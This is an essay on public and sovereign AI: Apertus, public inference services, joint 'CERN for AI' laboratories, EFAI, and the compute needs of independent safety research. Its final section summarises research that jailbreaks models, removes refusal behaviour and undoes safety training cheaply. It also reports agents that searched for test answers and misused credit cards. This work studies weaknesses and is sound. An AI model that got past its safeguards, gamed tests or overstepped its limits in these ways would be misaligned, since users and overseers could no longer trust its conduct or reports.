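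Full openness also lets developers learn from one another. Ai2 had published the data for OLMo 2 in the exact order used in training, so the Swiss team behind Apertus could train its own design on the same text and compare the two. The Swiss design reached the same error rate as OLMo 2 with 46% fewer tokens at 1 billion parameters and 30% fewer at 7 billion. No one could run that comparison against Llama or Qwen, because their training data is not public. Others can build on Apertus in turn. EPFL has used it for a framework for clinical models, and AI Singapore has made a Southeast Asian version.

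The other main benefit is support for small languages. The Swiss team collected nearly 47,000 training examples in the six written varieties of Romansh, which has about 60,000 speakers, and published them, so companies can use them too. Commercial developers would have had little reason to do this work. The headline figure is 1,811 languages, but the team kept most of them at the frequency at which they occur on the web, so hundreds of them have very little text. The team tested the model in 94 languages and tuned it on conversations in 149. Those numbers are better guides to how many languages the model can handle, and even 94 is probably too high for use at work.

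## Getting public models used

Apertus came out in September 2025 as a set of files that most people couldn't use. Swisscom (2025), the telecoms company that gave its business customers access to the model from the first day, noted that using it in practice also requires servers, cloud infrastructure or user interfaces. Public projects seldom have the money to provide these and keep them running.

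### What a released model still needs

An operator first loads the model onto chips. The parameters of Apertus 70B take up about 140 gigabytes at the usual two bytes each, more than one H100 can hold. According to CUDO Compute's *Scaling sovereign inference for national AI initiatives*, the model ran on a dedicated machine with eight H100s. Such a machine costs the same at night as at midday, so an operator that rents enough for the busiest hour pays for many idle machines at other times, while one that rents fewer makes people wait.

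The operator also needs a good deal of software around the model. Public AI's *Become a Model Partner*, a page for laboratories with models to host, lists a user interface, routing, failover (moving requests to another server when one breaks), data storage and compliance with privacy law. Safety filtering usually comes from a separate program, which checks the question before the model receives it and the answer before the user does. Search software finds documents for the model to draw on, and it can fail too. The Zurich agency Liip found that its city assistant got Zurich's population wrong partly because the search component had missed the newest source, according to Swissinfo's *Has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?*

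Public models also need updates. Martin Jaggi, who co-leads Apertus, told the IT company ti&m in 2026 that the team planned two releases a year. He expected a completely new model towards the end of 2026, but the roadmap now lists it for 2027. The original model's training data ends in spring 2024. Jaggi thinks this matters less than it used to because a model can look up recent facts on the web, but the operator then has to provide the web search.

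Research grants suit these tasks badly because grants end, while the cost of running a popular service keeps rising. Tan, Vincent and colleagues (2025) report in *If open source is to win, it must go public* that some research funding exists for training models but comparatively little for running them. One of the few exceptions they name is the National Deep Inference Fabric, an American facility that runs open models for researchers who want to study their internals.

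Public AI's *About the Inference Utility* (2025) describes national supercomputing centres as not set up to answer the public around the clock. These centres keep their chips busy by making jobs queue, but a chat service needs chips free whenever someone asks a question.

### The argument for public inference

Tan and colleagues point out that anyone with an ordinary computer can run most free software, so publishing the code goes a long way towards making it available. A large model, however, needs expensive chips every time somebody uses it. They call published parameters "inert" without inference, tuning and tools, and compare them to a free library so vast that only readers who can pay a private guide can find a book.

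They want governments to pay for running and tuning models as well as training them. They also want public bodies to pool user feedback, which is otherwise scattered among many hosts.

One objection is that commercial hosts already run open models cheaply. Tan and colleagues reply that hosts can change their terms, and that Meta can revoke the licence for its Llama models or stop releasing them. This argument is stronger for future models than for existing ones. Nobody can revoke the Apertus licence, and a user with a copy of the model can move to another host. By September 2026, nine providers besides Public AI had adopted Apertus 1.5, according to Moneycab's *Proton will Apertus in seinen KI-Assistenten integrieren*.

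The paper's download figures also fit the argument poorly. In May 2025, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B had 6 million monthly downloads on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models. Pythia, from the non-profit EleutherAI, had 900,000, and Ai2's OLMo 2 7B had 29,000. All three were free to download, and users had to find their own chips to run any of them. A lack of public hosting therefore can't explain why Llama had about 200 times as many downloads as OLMo. Quality and reputation probably explain much more of the gap.

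The argument is strongest for people whom commercial hosts serve badly, such as citizens who want a simple free assistant with public oversight, or researchers who need white-box access to a model too large for their own machines. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that Meta would also benefit if governments paid to run open models, because cheaper inference makes products built on those models more valuable.

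### Public AI's inference service

Joshua Tan, the paper's first author, is also involved in the best-known attempt to put it into practice. Public AI, a non-profit project, opened its Inference Utility on 2 September 2025, the day Apertus came out. Anyone can use it through a website, and developers can connect their own programs to it. It offers Apertus and Singapore's SEA-LION.

Load-balancing software passes each user's question to a partner's server, which runs the model with vLLM, an open-source program for serving language models. The partners include Amazon's AWS, the cloud companies Exoscale and CUDO, AI Singapore, and public computing centres in Switzerland and Australia. Public AI doesn't train on users' conversations by default. It has written separate standing instructions for the model in Switzerland and Singapore, and wants each community to decide its own.

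Public AI set aside more than 115,000 GPU-hours on 20 clusters for the launch month, according to its *With love, from Switzerland*. That equals about 160 chips running nonstop, or eight per cluster. Public AI compares this to the monthly consumer use of AI in a city the size of Geneva, which has about 200,000 people. If the comparison is right, serving all nine million people in Switzerland would take about 5 million GPU-hours a month, nearly as much as the entire training run of Apertus 70B. It would occupy about 7,000 chips, more than Isambard-AI has.

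Actual use has been much smaller. Public AI counted over 15,000 users and 300 developers in the first week. AWS (2026) puts later use at thousands of users a day, but that number is vague, and AWS is a supplier with a reason to make the project sound successful.

Donated chip time and advertising subsidies pay for free access. Public AI hopes governments will eventually provide steady funding, and it plans paid tiers for people who want more. At $1.50 per GPU-hour, the rate Tan and his co-authors use elsewhere, the launch capacity would cost about $170,000 a month, or about $2 million a year. A national government could easily afford that. Until one commits to funding the service, it fails the Public AI Network's test of permanence, because the donors can stop at any time.

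Public AI also depends heavily on Amazon. In *Behind the scenes* (2026), the team admits that it was fairly new to hosting and that Amazon staff helped work out how many clusters the launch needed. The Zurich installation keeps data in Switzerland but uses Amazon's products for sign-in and safety filtering. If Amazon withdrew, the load balancer could send questions to other partners, but the team would have to replace those products and find enough spare chips.

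### An Airbus for AI

In *Airbus for AI* (August 2025), Tan, Jackson and colleagues proposed a much larger organisation. They argued that countries such as Canada, Germany and Japan had produced a scattered set of publicly funded models that were "not actually being used". They blamed duplicated work between countries, and national laboratories that lacked product staff and risk capital and worried about copyright lawsuits. They also pointed to private national champions, which struggled to raise risk capital and to sell outside their home markets, and which could be bought by foreign companies, as when AMD bought Finland's Silo AI, which had used the public supercomputer LUMI.

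Their remedy copies the aircraft maker that European governments set up to compete with Boeing:

1. Each country picks one organisation with experience in some part of AI development, such as France's Mistral or the Barcelona Supercomputing Center.
2. These organisations form a "Public AI Company", which trains models jointly, shares chips and experts, and sells under one brand through one interface.
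3. Each national member adapts the models to its language, runs them in local data centres and deals with the public, much as national airlines buy and fly Airbus planes.

Governments could invest, provide public data and compute, or promise to buy the product. The company would start with two to four laboratories. The paper estimates that ten people with 100,000 GPU-hours, worth about $150,000, could build a first product from existing open models in three months. It opposes permanent national quotas and calls for a plan to close the company if it fails. One of its cautionary examples is Gaia-X, a European cloud project that it describes as politically driven.

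Pooling would reduce duplication and give the members more chips for each training run, but people could still choose not to use the resulting models. Mistral has a single management, private capital and a consumer product, yet by the paper's own figures its Le Chat assistant had less than 4% of the French market in July 2025, while ChatGPT had about 80% worldwide. A merger of laboratories with less product experience would probably do worse.

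Airbus also had customers who needed to buy aircraft from somebody, including some state-owned airlines. The closest equivalent for a public model is a promise by public services to use it. Tan and colleagues list this among several forms of support, but it addresses their diagnosis most directly. A drawback is that officials and the citizens they serve would have to put up with the model's mistakes if it were worse than what the services could otherwise buy.

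The authors concede that the world already has good enough open models, so they would start by hosting those. They saw a reason to train new ones later because most private companies seemed to be giving up on the initial training of large models. That reason has since weakened, as Amazon released its own open-weight model in 2026, according to Shivam's *AI in 2026*. Nvidia has also unveiled its Nemotron 4 models and committed over $100 billion to data centres and cloud capacity over five years, with a growing share for training open models, according to Mint's *Nvidia launches Nemotron 4 as Jensen Huang returns as CEO*.

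The Inference Utility is close to the first product the authors had in mind. It offers existing models through one interface and uses a similar number of GPU-hours. It showed that a small team could get several countries' computing centres to work together, but it has not yet attracted enough demand to justify a joint company.

### Who uses Apertus

Apertus had more than four million downloads on Hugging Face in its first year. That averages about 330,000 a month, 11 times OLMo 2 7B's downloads in May 2025, but Llama 3.1 8B had more downloads in that month than Apertus had all year. Downloads are a poor measure of use, because an automated system may fetch the same model repeatedly and a single copy can serve an entire government.

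Jaggi says the team can't fully track use of Apertus because anyone can run it privately. Oleg Lavrovsky, the community lead, told Swissinfo that he knew of at least 70 outside deployments and over 100 derivative models. Jaggi also counts more than 100 scientific publications based on the model, so it may have spread furthest in research.

The clearest example of government use is the canton of Ticino, whose computing centre installed a translation tool that runs on Apertus. EPFL's *Apertus powers in-house AI translation for Ticino* explains that the canton translates many documents between Italian and other languages, and often has to keep them confidential. The migration office benefits most. Switzerland's Federal Supreme Court is running a pilot. Jaggi also mentions a pilot by the City of Zurich, but the website he gives is ZüriCityGPT, which Liip describes as its own reference implementation.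 Liip had not used Apertus in any client project by September 2026.

Outside government, the Basel news site Bajour uses Apertus to prepare its daily newsletter and search years of cantonal parliament transcripts, according to CSCS. These modest uses suit the model because they all involve text in local languages, and Ticino can't send its documents to a foreign company.

### Hosting instead of building

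A government could get most of this without training a model from scratch. It could download the best open-weight model, tune it on local documents and run it on public machines. In Ticino, for example, any model that ran in the canton's own computing centre would meet the confidentiality requirement.

Swiss companies that sell privacy already offer the public model Apertus as one option among several. Clubic's *Proton signe avec Apertus pour une IA suisse souveraine* reports that Proton's assistant Lumo used the Chinese open-weight models Qwen and GLM before it added Apertus, which users have to select from a menu. The article recommends Lumo's other models for complex reasoning. Infomaniak, a Swiss cloud company, labels Apertus a "Swiss model in development" in its assistant and offers it beside two options that run on Qwen.

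Hosting is also much cheaper than training. Training Apertus 70B took 6 million GPU-hours, worth about $9 million at $1.50 each. The same money could have kept the Inference Utility at its launch capacity for more than four years and given users a model that scored higher than Apertus on most tests.

Governments still have reasons to train their own models. Ticino and the company Artificialy chose Apertus partly because it translates well between Swiss languages, though a government could also get that ability by training an open-weight model further, as Singapore does. A government that hosts a company's model can't check what went into the training data, which matters to researchers and perhaps to a court. It also depends on others for the next model. If Meta and Alibaba stopped releasing theirs, a country that had never trained one would need years to assemble the staff.

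Hosting first seems better, because a working service is useful whichever model it runs. Liip designed its city assistant so that it can swap models. A public service built the same way could use Apertus for translation and a stronger open-weight model for programming, then replace either when a better one appears. Governments could then save their training money for neglected languages and for research that needs open data.

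### Nvidia and Hugging Face

Governments mostly get open models from one private website, Hugging Face, whether they build or host models. The site has more than 18 million users and 3 million models. The Swiss team publishes Apertus there, and Public AI has offered its free inference there since September 2025.

On 3 September 2026, Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang (2026), promised in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* that the site would stay open to models from every developer and that users would not need Nvidia chips. How well his promise holds may depend on who runs the company. Huang resigned in November, raising doubts about Nvidia's commitment to open models, and returned after 11 days.

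Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face had not closed by early December 2026, and Nvidia expects to complete it in the first half of 2027 if regulators approve. The US Justice Department has asked whether the deal would let Nvidia capture a fundamental distribution point for AI, according to NDTV's *Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say*. Officials have also examined Nvidia's December 2025 purchase of SchedMD, whose open-source software helps run supercomputers. Public AI projects may therefore come to rely on Nvidia for chips, the software that allocates time on them, and the site that distributes the finished models.

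Hugging Face would be the easiest of these to replace. Its files are copies, and Apertus's licence would let any computing centre offer the model for download from its own server. Ticino's translation tool would keep working if the site closed. Attracting the same audience elsewhere would be harder, because developers look for models on Hugging Face and many of their programs download from it automatically. Nvidia would gain little by removing a public model. It could much more easily make its own models more prominent in search results, and it already calls itself the site's largest contributor of models and data.

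## Proposals for a joint public laboratory

The usual proposal for fixing the problem of small, overlapping national projects is a joint laboratory, or "CERN for AI". Twelve European countries founded the original CERN, near Geneva, in 1954. None of them could have matched American or Soviet physics on its own, and many of their best scientists were leaving for the United States. They pooled their money, and CERN became the world's leading particle physics laboratory.

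People now use the label "CERN for AI" for institutions with little in common. The Simon Institute for Longterm Governance, a think tank in Geneva, counted 14 prominent proposals and three existing projects under the label. Some would build models, some would only test other people's, and some are mainly about chips. RAND's *Assessing the Value of a CERN-Like Multinational Research Organization for AI* (2025) groups visions of such an institution into five concepts and finds no consistent view of its form, function or purpose. Supporters can even have conflicting aims, such as overtaking the American companies or stopping anyone from racing.

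### Four institutions with one name

The proposals are easiest to sort by what the institution would do.

A *shared compute* scheme would buy or reserve chips for researchers who work elsewhere. It would have no research programme of its own, so it would be a larger version of the grants EuroHPC already makes. The European Commission has mostly used the CERN comparison to describe this kind of scheme.

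A *safety research centre* would employ scientists to study how advanced models fail. Lewis Ho and colleagues proposed one, the "AI Safety Project", in *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023). The centre would need a lot of compute and access to the companies' best models, which they might refuse on security or commercial grounds. It could also hire people away from the companies' own safety teams.

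A *regional frontier developer* would itself train large models to give a group of countries its own alternative to American and Chinese ones. Most European proposals are of this kind.

The most ambitious version is a *single global project*, which would take over the most advanced training runs from everyone else. It is the only version that would require private companies to stop any of their work.

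| Type | Independence from private firms | Safety capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Shared compute | Some, if states own the machines | Only if safety researchers get a share of the hours |
| Safety research centre | Little, since it studies companies' models | High, if companies grant white-box access |
| Regional frontier developer | High, if its models are good enough to use | Depends on how it divides staff and compute |
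| Single global project | Complete, but everyone then depends on the project | Potentially the highest |

RAND suggests comparing the concepts with Porter's five forces, a tool business strategists use to judge how hard it is to do well in an industry. The forces are rivalry between existing firms, the threat of new ones, the threat of substitutes, and the bargaining power of suppliers and customers.

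By this analysis, a regional frontier developer has poor prospects. Its rivals are the best-financed companies in the world, a few chipmakers supply everyone, free open-weight models are a close substitute, and customers can switch. A safety research centre would have few rivals and no obvious substitute, because companies publish only part of what they learn. But it would depend on the companies it studies to supply the models, which would give them great power over it.

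A global project would score highest, because the law would remove its rivals and leave its customers with no alternative. This is a reason to be wary of the tool, since it measures how strong an institution would be, and critics of private AI companies fear strong institutions that have no competitors.

### From a European laboratory to a world monopoly

The most detailed European design comes from the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, in *Building CERN for AI* (2025) and an earlier report. The laboratory would aim to build trustworthy general-purpose AI. The EU would lead it, with partner countries able to join, and could set it up under existing law as a joint undertaking, like EuroHPC. The laboratory would have in-house teams, and programme directors would also back risky ideas, much as they do at ARPA, the American defence research agency.

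The think tank put the cost at roughly €30 billion to €35 billion over the first three years, mostly for compute. That is about the size of the EU's plan for seven AI gigafactories, which would have mostly private owners. According to AP's *EU lays out $11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories* (2026), the Commission hopes to attract €20 billion of private money on top of €10 billion in public funding.

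Supporters claim that a public laboratory would improve safety because it could work on making models understandable and reliable before making them bigger. A private company could do the same, but it would lose customers if it slowed down to do so. A public laboratory would have no customers, although ministers would still expect results.

*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, which Oxford's AI Governance Initiative published in November 2025, proposes that countries outside the two leading AI powers pool resources to develop advanced systems together. A coalition that extended beyond Europe could draw on more chips, money and engineers, and probably more electricity. It would also have to protect a valuable model in several jurisdictions. If one member's security services were careless, a thief could steal the work of all of them, so a wide coalition needs common security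 rules before it develops such a model.

Miles Brundage, who led work on preparing for very capable AI at OpenAI until 2024, would go further. He wants many countries and companies to pool their resources in a single civilian effort, possibly spread over several sites, to develop AI securely, safely and in the global interest. Companies would join the project instead of competing with it, so they would have less reason to cut corners on safety and could share what they learn about failures. Brundage offered this as a vision, without a budget or a charter. The main difficulty is that the companies it most needs have the most to lose by joining.

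The most drastic proposal would bring all frontier training runs into one facility, a CERN for AI. An International AI Agency would monitor how countries use compute, and the two institutions would reinforce each other. Future of Life Institute's *IAEA and CERN for AI* (2024) describes a $15,000 grant to Haydn Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge, to develop the proposal.

The scheme relies on control of chips:

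1. Countries sign a commitment to safe computing practices that inspectors can verify.
2. Only those countries may import enough chips to build up large amounts of compute.
3. The joint facility carries out the frontier training runs.
4. It shares the resulting models with members, under the agency's supervision.

A country that refused to sign would lose access to chips and, presumably, to the models. Because very few factories can make advanced chips, this would give the agency more leverage than most international bodies have. The leverage would be weakest against countries that can make their own chips, which China is trying to do. It would also depend on the United States agreeing to rules that bind its own companies, which design most of the chips and own much of the world's compute.

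The agency would also need to distinguish training from other uses of chips. A company could reasonably keep hundreds of thousands of chips to answer its users, but the same chips could train a model at night, so inspectors would have to check what the chips were doing as well as how many there were. As developers find ways to get the same performance from less compute, a training run that once needed a giant data centre would fit in a smaller one that nobody inspects.

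The institute's summary gives no budget, founding members or legal form for the facility, which is reasonable for a project that had not yet started. A closely related proposal, *MAGIC* (2023) by Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis, would allow only one consortium in the world to develop advanced AI. *MAGIC* explicitly leaves aside whether banning everyone else is politically feasible.

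Both designs offer the largest safety benefit in theory, since a laboratory with no rivals can stop whenever a test goes badly. They also put a great deal of trust in one organisation. If the only laboratory misjudged a model, no competitor could notice the mistake. A government that gained control of the laboratory would have a monopoly on the most capable systems.

The closer a proposed laboratory comes to the frontier, the less it can publish openly as CERN does. CERN's physicists can publish a measurement of the Higgs boson with little risk of harm, but a laboratory that trained a model able to find weaknesses in other people's software could not simply post it online. A regional laboratory with modest models can promise open science, while Belfield's facility would have to control who received its models.

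### What Brussels calls a CERN for AI

At the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025, Ursula von der Leyen claimed to have "launched the idea of a CERN of AI". The Commission then described its gigafactories as similar to one. AP reports that the seven sites would more than double the computing power of the EU's existing 19 AI data centres, but they would be separate businesses rather than a single laboratory.

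The Commission's plan for researchers is RAISE (Resource for AI Science in Europe), which began in late 2025 with a pilot budget of €107 million. It is a "virtual institute" with no central laboratory, and it coordinates funding, compute and training for scientists who use AI in fields such as medicine and materials.

RAISE has since started to collect donations. The Brussels Times' *EU initiative pushes AI tools for science but demands ethical research* reports that the Commission invited companies and foundations to pledge models, compute, software licences, data or money at a summit in Dublin in autumn 2026. Nvidia, Google DeepMind, Mistral, the publisher Elsevier and the Novo Nordisk Foundation were among the first to pledge. Donors must show support for science beyond their direct commercial interests, and the Commission will review progress every year.

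This closely resembles the American NAIRR pilot and shares its weakness of relying on gifts from AI companies. It may still be good for science. Under the same initiative, Mistral and the physics laboratory CERN agreed to build what the Commission calls the largest foundation model in physics, a general model that researchers can adapt to many tasks.

The Commission's frontier plan consists mainly of the Grand Challenge that the EUROPA consortium won. It comes closer to a frontier developer, but EUROPA is a temporary consortium with a single model to deliver. The Brussels Times' *EU unveils plan for multilingual AI dominance through open-source innovation* quotes Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president for technology, as saying the project would show that "we can match the best". The project is very unlikely to do so with a year's allocation of public compute.

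Germany and France have set up a smaller joint centre in Berlin, Saarbrücken and Paris through their national AI and computing institutes, DFKI and Inria. Deutschlandfunk Nova's *Deutschland und Frankreich gründen KI-Zentrum* reports that it will mostly develop AI for German and French industry and help the partners bid for large public projects. The German research minister, Dorothee Bär, also asked for safe and trustworthy AI at the launch. The centre will include a think tank on ethics and regulation, which can advise governments but is very different from a laboratory that studies how models work internally.

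### The European Future AI Initiative

EFAI is the first of these projects to propose a new research laboratory with its own staff. The seven founding states will own it through a European Digital Infrastructure Consortium (EDIC), a legal form that lets three or more EU countries run a joint project with the Commission's approval.

The EDIC will also pool the computing time that member countries and the EU provide. The laboratory will be a separate company, so the states can control it without running it day to day. Other countries may join later, and the Commission has promised to speed up approval.

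An advisory committee will help choose the laboratory's management, its first research directions and the rules for allocating public compute. According to Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI*, its members include Menna El-Assady of ETH Zurich, Bernhard Schölkopf of the Max Planck network and Piotr Sankowski, who runs the Polish research institute IDEAS. The researchers and entrepreneurs on the committee don't represent their countries or employers.

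The funding is less certain than the headline figure of more than €1 billion suggests. The private partners' €800 million is €160 million a year. CERN spends several times that each year, and the Centre for Future Generations wanted more than 60 times as much. Accounts also differ on who is paying. Super Express' *Powstanie europejskie laboratorium AI. Polska dołącza do technologicznej szarży* credits the whole sum to AMD and Schwarz Digits, the computing arm of the German retail group that owns Lidl, whereas the Élysée names the two only as examples.

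Part of the private contribution will be in kind, as compute and engineering help, and the partners haven't published the split. The split matters because €160 million in cash could pay for several hundred well-paid researchers and their equipment, while the same amount in AMD chip time couldn't pay for any researchers. AMD stands to gain because scientists who learn to write software for its chips are likely to want more of them.

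The states have not firmly promised the 100 million GPU-hours a year either. The Élysée says they plan to provide the hours, but according to the Polish account they are still examining whether to provide up to that number. At the $1.50 an hour that Joshua Tan and his co-authors used in their cost estimates, the full allocation would be worth about $150 million a year, nearly as much as the private pledges.

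The Élysée wants EFAI to pursue research that is too long-term for venture capital and too demanding for universities, under the heading "Beyond Large Language Models". Telecompaper, however, describes EFAI as a joint laboratory for frontier AI models meant to reduce reliance on American and Chinese providers. The laboratory could achieve the first aim without the second, since a major discovery about models of the physical world could still leave European ministries dependent on the same chatbot suppliers.

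The Élysée statement gives industrial competitiveness, scientific leadership, democratic resilience and technological sovereignty as the reasons for the initiative. It says EFAI will build a research laboratory that produces breakthroughs, keeps talented people in Europe and leads to new companies. Neither passage mentions safety, but the laboratory could still take up safety research if somebody argued for it, and the advisory committee is probably the place to do so.

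Even without a safety programme, EFAI's promised open science could help outside safety researchers if the laboratory published its models with their training data. However, the founders also want start-ups to commercialise some of the results, and investors in those start-ups will usually want technology that competitors can't download. The founders haven't said which licences will apply.

### How much of CERN these plans copy

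Holger Hoos and Morten Irgens accuse the Commission of playing with words. They are the chair and deputy chair of Cairne, a confederation of European AI laboratories that has campaigned for years for a joint research centre. They argue that neither the gigafactories nor the Commission's AI-in-science programme, which they call largely a bundle of funding calls, resembles CERN. Their article doesn't discuss EFAI, but it lists six features that they think made CERN succeed, and EFAI can be judged by them too.

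| CERN, according to Hoos and Irgens | EFAI as announced |
|---|---|
| An international treaty | A consortium under existing EU law |
| Independence from industry, with public money only | Public ownership, with €800 million from private partners |
| A scientific and a political delegate from each country on the governing body | Researchers and entrepreneurs on an advisory committee, as individuals |
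| Substantial funding over decades | Pledges for five years |
| One physical centre | Computing time from several countries |
| Scientists who visit, then take their knowledge home | An aim to keep talent in Europe, with no exchange scheme announced |

EFAI falls short on every criterion, though it comes closest on independence because the public consortium will own the laboratory. The most serious gaps seem to me to be the lack of a treaty and the five-year funding period. In Britain, a new government quickly shelved compute that its predecessor had promised. Ratifying a treaty would make it much harder for a state to leave quietly. Five years is also shorter than many scientists spend at a single laboratory.

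The other features matter less or have both advantages and drawbacks. CERN needed a single site because its accelerators are enormous. AI researchers can use a distant computer, although a large training run needs many chips in one place. Relying only on public money would protect the laboratory from private sponsors' interests, but governments would have to replace the €800 million of private money, and none of the seven has offered to.

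The best argument for the approach of the Commission and the seven governments is speed. The American physicist Isidor Rabi proposed a European laboratory at a UNESCO conference in 1950, and CERN's first accelerator started up in 1957. On a similar schedule, the AI laboratory would be running in the 2030s, whereas EFAI is due to open in 2027. The founders could start under EU law now and negotiate a treaty later, though governments may lose interest in the treaty once they have a working laboratory.

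Hoos and Irgens speak for the researchers who would staff and use such a centre, so they stand to benefit from a generous version of it. They also argue for sovereignty and do not mention AI safety, and a laboratory could have all six features without studying how models fail.

Kevin Frazier, an American legal scholar, objects to the comparison with CERN, arguing that the historical conditions that produced it are missing. In 1954, no company was racing to build accelerators, the United States supported the idea, and the founding states could keep military work out of the laboratory. Physicists who wanted to study high-energy particles had to go where the machine was, so CERN could attract them without outbidding other employers.

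In AI, by contrast, companies own the biggest computers and pay the best salaries, and armies want the results. EFAI's founders have in effect tried to recreate the old conditions by choosing research that they say private investors find too distant. The idea is sensible, but they may have picked the wrong fields. Google DeepMind already builds models of the physical world, and Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, has founded a company in Paris to do the same. Methods for checking what a model has learned, or for keeping control of one that resists, might have met the founders' own test better, because they are expensive to study on large models and hard to sell.

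### The case for an inspectorate instead

Other critics, mostly people worried about catastrophic risks, think the CERN idea distracts governments from a more useful institution, an equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The IAEA sets nuclear safety standards and sends inspectors to check that countries are not diverting nuclear material to weapons.

These critics think that political will and enforcement are scarcer than research. A research centre would help if the main obstacle to safety were that nobody knows how to make AI safe. In the Seoul commitments of 2024, companies promised to define the risks they would consider intolerable, but each company decides for itself which risks those are. The promises are voluntary, and another laboratory wouldn't make them binding.

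They then argue that the CERN for AI governments will pay for is a new laboratory that tries to catch up, which would probably be two or three generations behind and do little for safety. In their view, a merger of the leading companies combined with a pause by everyone else would help a great deal, but the companies' chief executives would never accept it. Even Mistral, which trails the leaders, would probably resist being merged into a consortium.

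Supporters first want an international agreement on red lines, things no developer may do or build, and soon after, a body to verify compliance. The Vienna Convention on the ozone layer similarly came before the Montreal Protocol, which set detailed limits that governments tightened over the years. Supporters also point out that the heads of the leading AI companies have asked for international oversight. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind have both called for something like the International Atomic Energy Agency, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic has said he could imagine a worldwide treaty with enforcement.

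The dilemma is a persuasive objection to EFAI, which closely resembles the first version. It is a weaker objection to a safety research centre, which would neither try to catch up with the leading developers nor require them to merge. Proposing such a centre seems the natural response to this argument, but few governments have done so.

The nuclear precedent is also weaker than it looks. The IAEA began work in 1957, 13 years before the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the main agreement it now polices, came into force. By then it had staff who understood reactors. The agency still runs its own laboratories near Vienna, where scientists analyse samples that inspectors bring back. An AI inspectorate would need people who had trained large models, or it would have to take the companies' explanations on trust. Few such people work outside the companies, and a public laboratory is one of the only places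 that could train more.

AI would also be harder to inspect than uranium. Enrichment plants are large and leave physical traces, whereas a trained model is a file that someone can copy in minutes. Inspectors could watch the data centres, as Belfield's agency would, but they would still need tests that detect dangerous abilities and that developers couldn't easily cheat. Nobody has a reliable set yet, and creating one is a research problem, so the claim that enforcement is the main bottleneck is only partly true.

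An inspectorate isn't clearly easier to achieve politically, either. A European laboratory needs a handful of willing governments, whereas red lines with inspectors need the United States and China. Company leaders who endorse a global regulator take on no obligation until one exists. Still, if the aim is to make the most capable models safer, an agreement covering the companies that build them would do more than a laboratory that builds its own models.

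## Whether independent safety research lacks compute or access to models

An agreement covering the companies that build the most capable models may be years away. Until then, much of the outside scrutiny of those models falls to universities and non-profits. Governments can give these researchers GPU-hours, but they can't hand over a private company's model. Public compute therefore adds more to safety if the researchers lack compute than if they lack access to models.

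### What the experiments cost

The cheapest experiments use the same interface that customers use. In *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (2023), Patrick Chao and colleagues had one language model write prompts to get past another's refusals, read the replies and try again. This method often succeeded in fewer than 20 attempts and cost about three cents per success.

Researchers need a model's parameters to study what happens inside it. Andy Arditi and colleagues (2024) compared the activity inside 13 open-weight chat models as they processed harmful and harmless requests, and found a single pattern in each that controlled refusal. Removing it made the model answer harmful requests, and adding it made the model refuse harmless ones. The team estimated that doing this to a model with 70 billion parameters would cost less than $5. Mapping a model in detail takes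 far more compute. Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope (2024) uses more than 400 small networks to break down the activity inside Google's Gemma 2 models into patterns that people can try to interpret. Training them took over a fifth of the compute that went into GPT-3, or about 50,000 GPU-hours on an H100.

Retraining can also be cheap. Simon Lermen and colleagues (2023) used one GPU and less than $200 to undo the safety training of Meta's Llama 2-Chat models, including the 70-billion-parameter version. Xiangyu Qi and colleagues (2023) did something similar to a closed model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, through OpenAI's paid fine-tuning service, using ten examples at a cost of less than $0.20.

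Researchers who want to know how a behaviour arises may have to train a model from scratch, so that they control what it learns from. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien and colleagues filtered text about biological threats out of the training data of models with 6.9 billion parameters. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on the missing material. Training each model on about 550 billion tokens took an estimated 18,000 GPU-hours. Britain's largest AIRR grant would cover the training of more than 70 such models.

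The newest kind of research involves observing agents, which are models that work through long tasks on their own by calling tools and writing code. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), Sayash Kapoor and colleagues tested nine models on nine sets of tasks. The 21,730 runs cost about $40,000. The team used language models to read the records and found that some agents had searched the web for the test itself instead of doing the task, and some had misused credit cards while booking flights.

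| Research | Published example | Cost | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing through the interface | Chao and colleagues | About $0.03 per success | Black-box |
| Studying internals | Arditi and colleagues | Under $5 per model | White-box |
| Studying internals in detail | Gemma Scope | About 50,000 GPU-hours | White-box |
| Retraining | Lermen and colleagues | Under $200 | White-box |
| Training from scratch | O'Brien and colleagues | About 18,000 GPU-hours per model | Training data and code, but no company's model |
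| Watching agent runs | Kapoor and colleagues | About $40,000 | Black-box, plus full records of the runs |

Most of these sums are small next to a researcher's salary. But the list is biased towards cheap work, because researchers can't publish experiments they couldn't afford to run. The costs also mostly exclude the several failed attempts that usually come before the final method.

### Evidence that compute is short

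Universities have been losing ground in AI research for more than a decade. *The De-democratization of AI* (Ahmed and Wahed, 2020) found that companies' share of deep learning papers at ten leading AI conferences had risen steadily, and faster after 2012. The largest technology firms accounted for most of the increase. The measure exaggerates the shift a little, because it counts a paper as a company's even if only one of its authors works there and the rest are at universities.

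In *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (2024), Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues sorted notable machine learning models by training compute and by who built them. Academic teams working alone built roughly 65% of the most compute-intensive models in the early 2010s and about 10% by the early 2020s. Over the same period, academics increasingly based their research on open models from industry. Besiroglu and colleagues worry that universities will scrutinise influential models less as a result.

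The two trends happened together, but that doesn't prove a lack of compute caused the decline. Companies also hired away many of the people who could train large models, and academic groups often lack engineers who specialise in the hardware. Using companies' open models may also be a sensible choice for universities, since it saves them the cost of training their own.

For *$100K or 100 Days*, Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues (2024) surveyed 50 academics at 35 institutions, and about two-thirds rated their satisfaction with their computing resources at three or lower out of five. They then used 2,000 GPU-hours to measure how fast typical academic machines could train well-known models. Pythia-1B, a model with a billion parameters, originally took three days to train on 64 GPUs. With better settings, four GPUs could train it in 18 days, using 72 GPU-days instead of 192.

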